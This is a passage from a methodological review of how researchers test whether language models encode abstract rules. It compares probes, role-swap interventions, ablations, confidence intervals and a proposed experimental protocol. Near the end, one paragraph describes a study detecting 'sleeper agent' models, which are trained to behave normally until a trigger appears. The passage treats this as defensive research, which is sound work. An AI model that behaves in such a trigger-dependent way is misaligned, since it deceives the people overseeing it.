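A patch from one particular prompt brings that prompt's words with it. Li and Webb reduced this problem by averaging over many prompts. In the small transformers they trained on ABA and ABB, they took the residual stream at the third token of the complete example, which is where the two rules diverge. For each layer l, they averaged the state over 1,000 ABA prompts to get μₗ(ABA), and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get μₗ(ABB). To swap the role in a new ABA prompt, they changed the state at that token to

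hₗ ← hₗ − μₗ(ABA) + μₗ(ABB)

at every layer, and did the reverse for ABB prompts. The tokens in the prompt stayed the same.

The averaging works because they used each pair of tokens in both orders, so the same tokens came third equally often under both rules. Suppose that the state is the sum of a role vector r and a token vector eₜ, and write ē for the average token vector. Then

μ(ABB) − μ(ABA) = (r_B + ē) − (r_A + ē) = r_B − r_A

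The token part cancels. If the model has a shared code for roles, this one difference should work whichever token comes third.

They call the share of test prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer required by the opposite rule the flip rate. This is stricter than the patching score, because a small movement towards the expected answer counts for nothing. They used 400 test prompts with freshly drawn tokens, and recorded the flip rate when a model's accuracy first reached 95%. (Models with too few training examples never generalised.)

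| What Li and Webb varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (vocabulary of 10,000) | 200 examples: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role in training | All of them: near 0% | None: 98% |

Li and Webb conclude that diverse training data causes symbolic mechanisms to emerge. The four comparisons give results in the same direction, but some are better controlled than others.

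The models trained on 200 examples had learned their training set but failed on new prompts, so a low flip rate is unsurprising. In the comparison of two rules with ten, the ten rules were also longer, at five tokens instead of three, and the researchers moved the swap to the fifth token, where ABABA and ABABB first differ. The longer patterns could have contributed to the increase.

The effect of vocabulary size is the most interesting, because a model with 100 tokens solved new prompts almost perfectly but had a flip rate of only 5%. Li and Webb attribute this to a solution based on first-order statistics (associations with single tokens). But they drew the tokens at random for each prompt, so if the draw was unbiased, the third token alone gives no information about the rule. The model must have combined it with at least one other token.

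The model may have learned each pair separately. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 tokens, so with two million training prompts, the model saw each pair about 200 times in the complete example. With 10,000 tokens there are almost 100 million pairs, and the training data could include at most 2% of them, too few for learning them separately to work. A model with a separate code for each pair would generalise to new combinations of example and query, but an average over many pairs would contain almost nothing that applied to another pair. Li and Webb don't test this explanation. The model could also compare the tokens at a later position, which the swap doesn't affect. In either case, a low flip rate means that this vector at this position doesn't control the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model lacks a rule.

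The flip rate also depends on training time. In a 12-layer model with a vocabulary of 50, the flip rate was 0% when accuracy first reached 95%, and it rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer model took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96.2% when it did. The same accuracy on a task can evidently come from different mechanisms, even in one model at different times.

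### What reversed roles add

The bias experiment shows especially clearly that accuracy alone doesn't reveal how a model solves the task. When every token appeared in only one role during training, accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its ceiling while the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero.

The fully biased models with 100 tokens also failed the reversed-role test that Li and Webb used, described earlier. The role swap works only if the role is at a particular position and adding one vector can change it. The reversed-role test doesn't depend on either condition because it changes only the prompt and checks the answer, so a model that stored the rule in an unexpected place would still pass.

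But a model that fails may never have learned the relation, or it may have learned both the relation and the association with tokens and relied on the association when they conflicted. Testing the biased models on tokens with no fixed role would help separate these explanations, because the association could neither help nor hurt performance on those tokens.

The near-zero flip rate needs careful interpretation. According to the appendix, the researchers measured it on reversed prompts, which the biased models already got wrong without any intervention, so it is hard to know what a "flip" means without the answers from both before and after the swap. The role vectors also came from prompts that respected the training roles. With full bias, the tokens in third place then differ between the rules, so the token part of the vectors no longer cancels.

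The paper also reports two very different flip rates for a vocabulary of 100 tokens, without explaining why. The plotted bias runs, which used that vocabulary according to the appendix, start at 98% with no bias, but the comparison of vocabulary sizes gives 5%. Differences in training time could account for the gap, since the flip rate rises late in training. The direction of the bias effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

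Li and Webb found similar results in a binding task. For example, a model reads that Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, then must say which attribute belongs to Bob (the real prompts used arbitrary tokens). They tested transfer more strictly by estimating the vectors on half of the entities and swapping them on the other half. The flip rate was 100% without bias and 44% with full bias.

### Ablations that don't target the rule

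Zhang and colleagues also support their probe results with interventions. They removed attention heads from five models in three orders and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the heads they call composition-oriented, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and slowest when they started with the heads they call preservation-oriented.

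These results show that some heads matter more than others for GSM8K. They provide little evidence about the rule that the probe decodes, because the researchers did not select the heads for encoding it. Instead, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every step while the model answered ten maths questions, and ranked the heads by a composition score minus a preservation score. The composition score measures how well the lengths for two heads jointly predict their next values, beyond what either predicts alone. The preservation score measures the predictive information that the two heads share.

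A linear rule probe depends on a vector's direction, which can't be determined from its length. If a head produced one vector for ABBA and another of the same length for ABAB, swapping the two would leave every score unchanged. The ranking could therefore identify useful heads well and still miss the ones that encode the rule.

Their experiments on whole layers have a different gap. They removed the contribution of one layer and measured how much the update of a later layer changed:

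D = ‖Δₗ − Δ̃ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

Here Δₗ is the later layer's normal update and Δ̃ₗ its update after the removal. Middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. But D measures a change in activations, not in the answer, and it doesn't correct for the size of what the researchers removed. A layer could disturb later layers more just because it writes a larger vector, regardless of what that vector encodes. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the disturbance comes from size.

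To connect the ablations to the rule, the researchers could rank heads by how well a rule probe on each head's output transfers between vocabularies, then remove the best ones and measure how often the model completes ABBA with new words. A second task with the same words but no rule, such as repeating the last word, would show whether the damage is specific to the rule. Yang and colleagues come much closer to this because they selected heads by their effect on the rule and measured performance on the same rule task, but they also did not include a second task without the rule.

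### Tokens with no fixed meaning

Changing the prompts can also provide causal evidence. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trains transformers on problems from group theory, which studies operations such as addition on a clock face. Each sequence assigns new tokens to the group elements, so "cat" might stand for three hours in one sequence and seven in another. The model must infer what the tokens mean from the other facts in the sequence.

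The transformers were nearly perfect at this and generalised to groups that were not in their training data. They can't be relying on a fixed meaning for each token, but several methods could still produce the right answers. The paper constructs sets of sequences that test particular methods, and identifies three methods that the models consistently learn. One is commutative copying. If the sequence shows that combining "cat" with "dog" gives "jar", a dedicated head can copy "jar" as the answer to "dog" with "cat". The other two are recognising the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, and using group membership to narrow down the valid answers.

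Commutative copying works for any tokens, so it would pass a test on a new vocabulary. But it depends only on order not mattering, and a model that used nothing else would capture very little of the group's structure. The head also has to carry "jar" to the output. A causal test can thus show both that a model uses an abstract relation and that this relation is simpler than the one the researcher used to describe the task.

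### When the intervention creates the effect

Interventions can put a model into states that no prompt would produce. For example, setting an attention head's output to zero does this if the output is never close to zero in normal use. The later layers then receive input unlike any they were trained on, which may contribute as much to a drop in accuracy as the loss of information does.

Patching from a real prompt is safer because each copied activation occurred in some run, but the combination may still be new. After the ABB patch described above, the activations at "cat" and "sun" come from the ABB prompt and the rest come from the ABA prompt.

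The role swap used by Li and Webb raises a more specific concern because it acts at every layer, and additions to the residual stream accumulate. Suppose that the difference between the roles is a constant vector d from the first layer onwards, and that no later layer compensates for the change. Twelve additions would then give

μ(ABA) + 12d = μ(ABB) + 11d

This is far beyond the average state for a real ABB prompt. The method description includes no correction for this build-up. The high flip rates would still show that the direction can control the answer, but perhaps only at a strength the model never reaches by itself. Swapping at one layer at a time, and comparing the sizes of the edited and natural states, would show whether the direction also controls the answer at natural strengths.

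Li and Webb also trained networks without attention. The flip rate in these networks was also 100%, but the swap changed the hidden vector for the whole sequence at once, so it can't show where the role is stored. Li and Webb leave open how these networks implement the mechanism.

An intervention with no effect can mislead too. If two heads both supply the rule and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. Removing heads cumulatively, as Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did, partly solves this, because it eventually removes the backup too. But each removal moves the model further from its normal state, so the comparison with random heads becomes more important as more heads are removed.

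## Evidence required for a claim of abstraction

Researchers need an intervention only if they claim that a model uses a rule. Probes alone can support some weaker claims, which can still be worth making. A paper should say which claim it makes, because each claim needs a different test and has different results that would count against it.

### Five claims about a rule

| Claim | Minimum test | Result that defeats it | What a token-identity probe adds |
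|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is decodable | A stated kind of probe beats chance on held-out items | The probe does no better than guessing | A check that the activations and labels line up |
| It is decodable beyond a surface baseline | The probe beats the best score from the text, the word embeddings and an untrained model | One of these baselines does as well | A hint about which words the rule probe could exploit |
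| It transfers to unseen words | The probe beats the same baselines on new vocabularies, over several splits | Accuracy falls to the baseline although the model still completes the pattern | Nothing essential |
| Its code is invariant to words | Strong token-identity probes fail where the rule probe transfers | Any probe recovers any of the words | The test itself |
| The model uses it | Changing the code produces the answer that the other rule requires | A random change of the same size does as much | A check that the change left the words readable |

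Invariance is the only claim that needs a token-identity probe. If h is an activation, y the rule and w the words in the item, an invariant code satisfies

p(h | y, w) = p(h | y)

If a model encodes a rule abstractly, changing the words while keeping the rule the same should not change the activation. A rule probe can't test this, as the factorised code example showed.

Exact invariance is probably too strict a requirement for the whole residual stream. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proved that different prompts almost surely produce different states, and this applies to two ABBA items with different words. A more realistic claim sets a limit, for example that no probe of a stated kind recovers more than 0.2 bits about any word. A researcher can also claim invariance for only part of the state, and test this by projecting the state onto the direction that the rule probe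 uses and trying to recover the words from that one number.

A model can use a rule even if its internal code for that rule varies with the tokens. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues identified affect the answer as a rule would, but the heads' outputs keep some token information. Researchers who have shown that a model uses a rule therefore need to show that the code is invariant across tokens only if they claim it is.

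It helps to write down, before running the experiment, which result would defeat the claim. Zhang and colleagues tabulate three analyses for each of five models, and all 15 entries are ticks for "the same qualitative pattern". The models include Gemma, whose curves the researchers call noisier, and Llama, whose layers alternate between the two kinds of head. The researchers explain that the pattern doesn't have to be centred or contiguous, which may be true, but they don't say which results would have counted as a cross.

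### A protocol for ABA and ABB

The study starts with 60 single-token words, none of them variants or translations of another. The researcher divides them at random into three groups of 20, one each for training, tuning and testing. There are six ways to assign the groups to these roles, and the researcher runs all six for each of ten random divisions. This gives 60 estimates of transfer instead of the two that a single pair of vocabularies provides.

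Within a group, the researcher uses every ordered pair of words to make one example of each rule. For "cat" and "dog", these are "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB), which contain the same words and end in the same one. There are 380 ordered pairs and so 760 examples, in which every word fills every position equally often under both rules. Each example then goes into a longer item, after another example of the same rule and before an unfinished one:

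> ABA: sun cup sun, cat dog cat, hat bee,
>
> ABB: cup sun sun, dog cat cat, bee hat,

The correct answer to both is "hat". The researcher mainly measures the activation at the last word of the second example, here "cat". A left-to-right model has not processed "hat" or "bee" at that point, so the activation can't contain the answer. The researcher also records the activation at the final comma, where the model has to produce the answer, but a rule probe there might detect only which of the two query words comes next.

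Even after this balancing, a probe can still distinguish ABB from ABA because only ABB has an immediate repetition. Testing the probe on a few AAB examples, such as "cat cat dog", can show how it uses this cue. If it labels them ABB, it is responding to an immediate repetition anywhere in the example rather than specifically to a match between the last two words.

The researcher runs both probes on each layer's residual update and on the state after that layer. The update helps locate the layer that adds rule information. Any claim that information about word identity has disappeared must be based on the state.

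#### Matching the two probes

Both probes should use the same activations, preprocessing and type of classifier. The main text of Zhang and colleagues' paper describes the token-identity probe as identical to the rule probe except for its label, but the appendix adds a PCA step and a different way of splitting the data. PCA is useful if both probes use it. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which trains probes to detect concepts in language models, varies the number of PCA components from one to the full width of the activations to limit how much a linear probe can learn. A rule study could plot both probes' accuracies over the same range, calculating the components from the training items only.

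The researcher has to train and test the token-identity probe within one group of words. The 760 items come from 190 pairs of words, with four items for each pair. The pairs are split into five folds, and in each round both probes train on 608 items and are tested on the held-out 152. That gives the token-identity probe about 30 training items per word. The researcher also tests the rule probe on the new vocabulary.

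Repeating the training with 76, 152 and 304 items shows whether 608 is enough. If token accuracy is still rising at 608, a low score isn't evidence that the word is missing. The researcher should also train a second token-identity probe for the word that occurs only once ("dog" in the example), because that word must not be decodable from an invariant code either.

Tuning matters more than it may seem. A regularised linear probe minimises

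loss(Wh) + λ‖W‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the activations double in size, weights half as large make the same predictions at a quarter of the penalty. A fixed λ therefore restrains the probe less at layers with larger activations, and a curve across layers can rise for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues fixed the penalty for their rule probe, and Li and Webb fixed theirs and applied it to raw activations. It is safer to rescale the activations at each layer and choose λ separately for each probe and layer, from the same list of values. For the rule probe, the researcher chooses λ on the tuning vocabulary. For the token-identity probe, this has to be done within the training folds.

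#### Untrained models

Researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning, on several copies of the model with random weights. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing probes with probes trained on random representations, and the earlier result from He and colleagues shows how high such a baseline can be.

Two randomised versions of the model are useful as controls. In the first, all the weights are random, so "cat" and "dog" no longer have similar embeddings. The second keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo. If the probe scores well only on the second, it is probably using something in the embeddings, such as similarity of meaning. If it scores well on both, the arrangement of words and positions is enough to produce that score, and only accuracy above that level can be attributed to the trained layers.

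Untrained models are also a useful check on some interventions. Sutter and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model. This is a reason to prefer simple interventions, such as adding the average difference between two sets of activations, to ones that have to be trained.

#### Correct and incorrect trials

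The researcher should score the rule probe separately on items the model completes correctly and items it gets wrong. Yang and colleagues restricted their patching and attention analyses to prompts the model answered correctly. That makes sense for studying how the model succeeds, but it can't show what differs when the model fails.

If a probe reads the rule equally well on correct and incorrect trials, the problem probably lies in a later step, such as finding the right word. Datta and colleagues found an extreme case in letter counting, where probes could read the count but the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. In a rule study, the most interesting errors are those where the model gives the other rule's answer. If the probe also reads the other rule on those trials, this supports the claim that the model uses the code, although something earlier could have caused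 both the probe's error and the model's.

A model with 95% accuracy would make only about 38 errors on 760 items, too few to estimate the probe's accuracy on incorrect trials precisely. The researcher can generate more items by changing the first example and the query. The probe's accuracy should also be computed separately for each rule and then averaged. A model that tends to answer as if every item were ABA will make most of its errors on ABB items, so a probe that always predicted ABB would otherwise look accurate on the incorrect trials.

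#### The intervention

Researchers who want to claim use can test the direction that the probe found. Barez and colleagues describe a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation that a probe reads. For two rules, let r be the rule probe's direction, scaled to length 1, h the activation in the ABA item and h′ the activation in the matching ABB item. The patched activation is

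h ← h + (r · h′ − r · h) r

Everything orthogonal to r stays the same. The researcher makes this change at the last word of both complete examples, one layer at a time, and records the flip rate. In the item above, "hat" should become "bee". The researcher then compares this flip rate with the rate for changes of the same length in random directions.

A high flip rate on new words is strong evidence that the model uses the rule. A flip rate near zero leaves the claim without support, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores the rule, because the model may have a backup route to the same answer.

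### How precise the accuracies are

If a probe gets a share a of n independent test items right, the approximate 95% interval is

a ± 1.96 √( a(1 − a) / n )

Zhang and colleagues tested 120 items in each direction, and a probe could score 50% on them from the last three words alone. With 120 items, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 4.56 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%. A score of 57% in one direction would therefore be weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond those words. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,070 independent items.

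Items that share words are not independent. If a probe has trouble with "cat", it may get every item ending in "cat" wrong. When each word ends m items and errors on those items have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of items is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 120 items end in 20 different words, with six items per word and a correlation of 0.2 between results for items that share a word, the effective number of items is 60. The interval grows from 9 to about 13 points either way. If the probe got all six items right or all six wrong for each word, there would be only 20 independent results and the interval would be 22 points either way.

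Reusing words in several prompts can make a confidence interval too narrow, because prompts that share a word may succeed or fail together. Datta and colleagues put each word into all of their templates, and they list five for base models. With five templates, a test set of 150 words has 750 prompts. At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either way if we treat the prompts as independent, but about 6 if the five prompts for each word always succeed or fail together.

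#### Resampling by word

The formula for n_eff needs a value for ρ, and it assumes that each item belongs to one word. In a rule experiment, "cat dog cat" belongs to both "cat" and "dog". A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, can handle this if the researcher draws words instead of items:

1. Draw 20 words from the 20 test words, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
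2. Give each item a weight equal to the product of the number of times its two words came up. If "cat" came up twice and "dog" three times, "cat dog cat" counts six times. If either is missing, the item counts zero times.
3. Calculate the weighted accuracy.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The researcher compares the trained model with an untrained one by calculating the difference between their accuracies in each resample, using the same words for both. This is better than checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap, because some words may be hard for both models.

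Resampling the test words doesn't account for the choice of training words. The 60 runs in the protocol show how much that choice matters, but they aren't independent, because they all reuse the same 60 words. Dividing the spread of their results by √60 would therefore make the average look much more precise than it is.

#### Testing many layers

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If none of them encoded the rule and the tests were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give at least one false positive with a probability of

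1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

The simplest solution is to choose one layer using the tuning vocabulary and test only that layer on the test vocabulary. If the researcher wants to make claims about all 32 layers, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 32. With 120 independent items and a chance level of 50%, this raises the accuracy needed for significance in a one-sided test from about 58% to about 64%.

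Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring layers have similar residual streams and tend to produce the same errors. The word bootstrap can take this into account. Let aₗ be the accuracy at layer l, aₗ* its accuracy in one resample and sₗ the standard deviation of aₗ* over all resamples. For each resample, the researcher finds the largest deviation at any layer,

M = maxₗ |aₗ* − aₗ| / sₗ

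and sets c to the value that M exceeds in only 5% of resamples. The intervals aₗ ± c·sₗ then cover all the layers together with roughly 95% confidence. To claim that the rule appears in the middle of the network, the researcher should apply the same method to the differences between middle and outer layers, since one layer can be significant and another not even when their accuracies are almost the same.

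### Three studies against the five claims

| Claim | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Li and Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Plots show rule accuracy rising in the middle layers | Outputs of two groups of heads resemble each other mainly by role | Late layers reveal the answer that the rule requires |
| Beyond a surface baseline | Unclear, because three visible words are enough for 50% | Random tokens remove associations with particular words | Late-layer probes succeed where the last token points the wrong way |
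| Transfers to unseen words | The probe transfers between two vocabularies by an unstated amount | The chosen heads also matter on new prompts with random tokens | Role vectors work on freshly drawn tokens after diverse training |
| Invariant to words | Unproven, because the token probe covers one word and only the update | No, because the heads keep some token information | Head outputs group by rule, which doesn't exclude leftover token information |
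| Used by the model | Untested, because the head ablations measure maths accuracy | Yes, because patching and ablation both affect the rule task | Yes after diverse training, because role swaps flip nearly every answer |

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim about invariance but have the least direct evidence that the model uses a rule. Their design could support a good claim about transfer if they published the accuracies and scored the probe separately for each three-word prefix. Yang and colleagues have the best evidence that a large pretrained model uses a rule. Li and Webb's evidence is also strong, but comes from small models that they trained only on this kind of task.

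A claim of abstraction also applies to a particular version of a model. Barez and colleagues note that an algorithm can persist during training while the components that carry it out change. In Li and Webb's experiments, one model solved the task long before the role swap had any effect. Two checkpoints with the same accuracy could therefore differ in the last row of the table.

### Published guidance and its disagreements

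Recent surveys agree that high probe accuracy alone establishes little about a model's computation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "crisis of confidence" in early probing research that led to control tasks and stronger baselines. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, warns that a probe may exploit spurious correlations. The problem is older than language models, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which evaluates how sensitive concept probes are to nuisance features, cites a 1995 article by Samuel Messick on the validity of psychological tests.

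Barez and colleagues give the most specific advice. They ask researchers to:

- report control-task baselines
- use the simplest adequate probe
- test causal relevance
- show trends across layers as well as the peak
- distinguish encoding from use
- check that results are stable across seeds and data splits

For a rule probe, the last item should mainly mean new vocabularies. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution for a given training set, so rerunning it with another seed changes little unless the seed also changes the data.

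Datta and colleagues, who left out control tasks, disagree about the first item. They note that Hewitt and Liang accept splits with no shared words as a way to prevent memorisation, and their argument is stronger for tests on new words. It would be more useful to require evidence against memorisation and let researchers choose how to provide it. Datta and colleagues also used activation patching to test causal relevance, so leaving out one standard control didn't make their study weak.

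Simple probes are suitable for testing whether a model encodes a rule in an accessible form, because they make the test harder to pass. But when a token-identity probe is used to show that information about the words is absent, a simple probe may miss that information just because it is too weak. A study of invariance therefore needs a simple probe for the rule and the strongest available probe for the words. Using a strong probe is closer to what Pimentel and colleagues recommended for estimating information.

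Researchers also disagree over whether a probing paper must address whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, probing alone doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability. They approve of using probes to generate causal hypotheses but not to support them. Yet they also defend a 2024 detection study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. It examined "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. A simple linear detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the data used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

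A reliable correlate is enough to raise an alarm, so that study didn't need to show that the model used the detector's direction. That standard would also be fair for a paper that claims only that ABA and ABB are decodable on new words. A paper that claims the model uses the rule to complete the pattern has to show that changing the rule's representation changes the answer.
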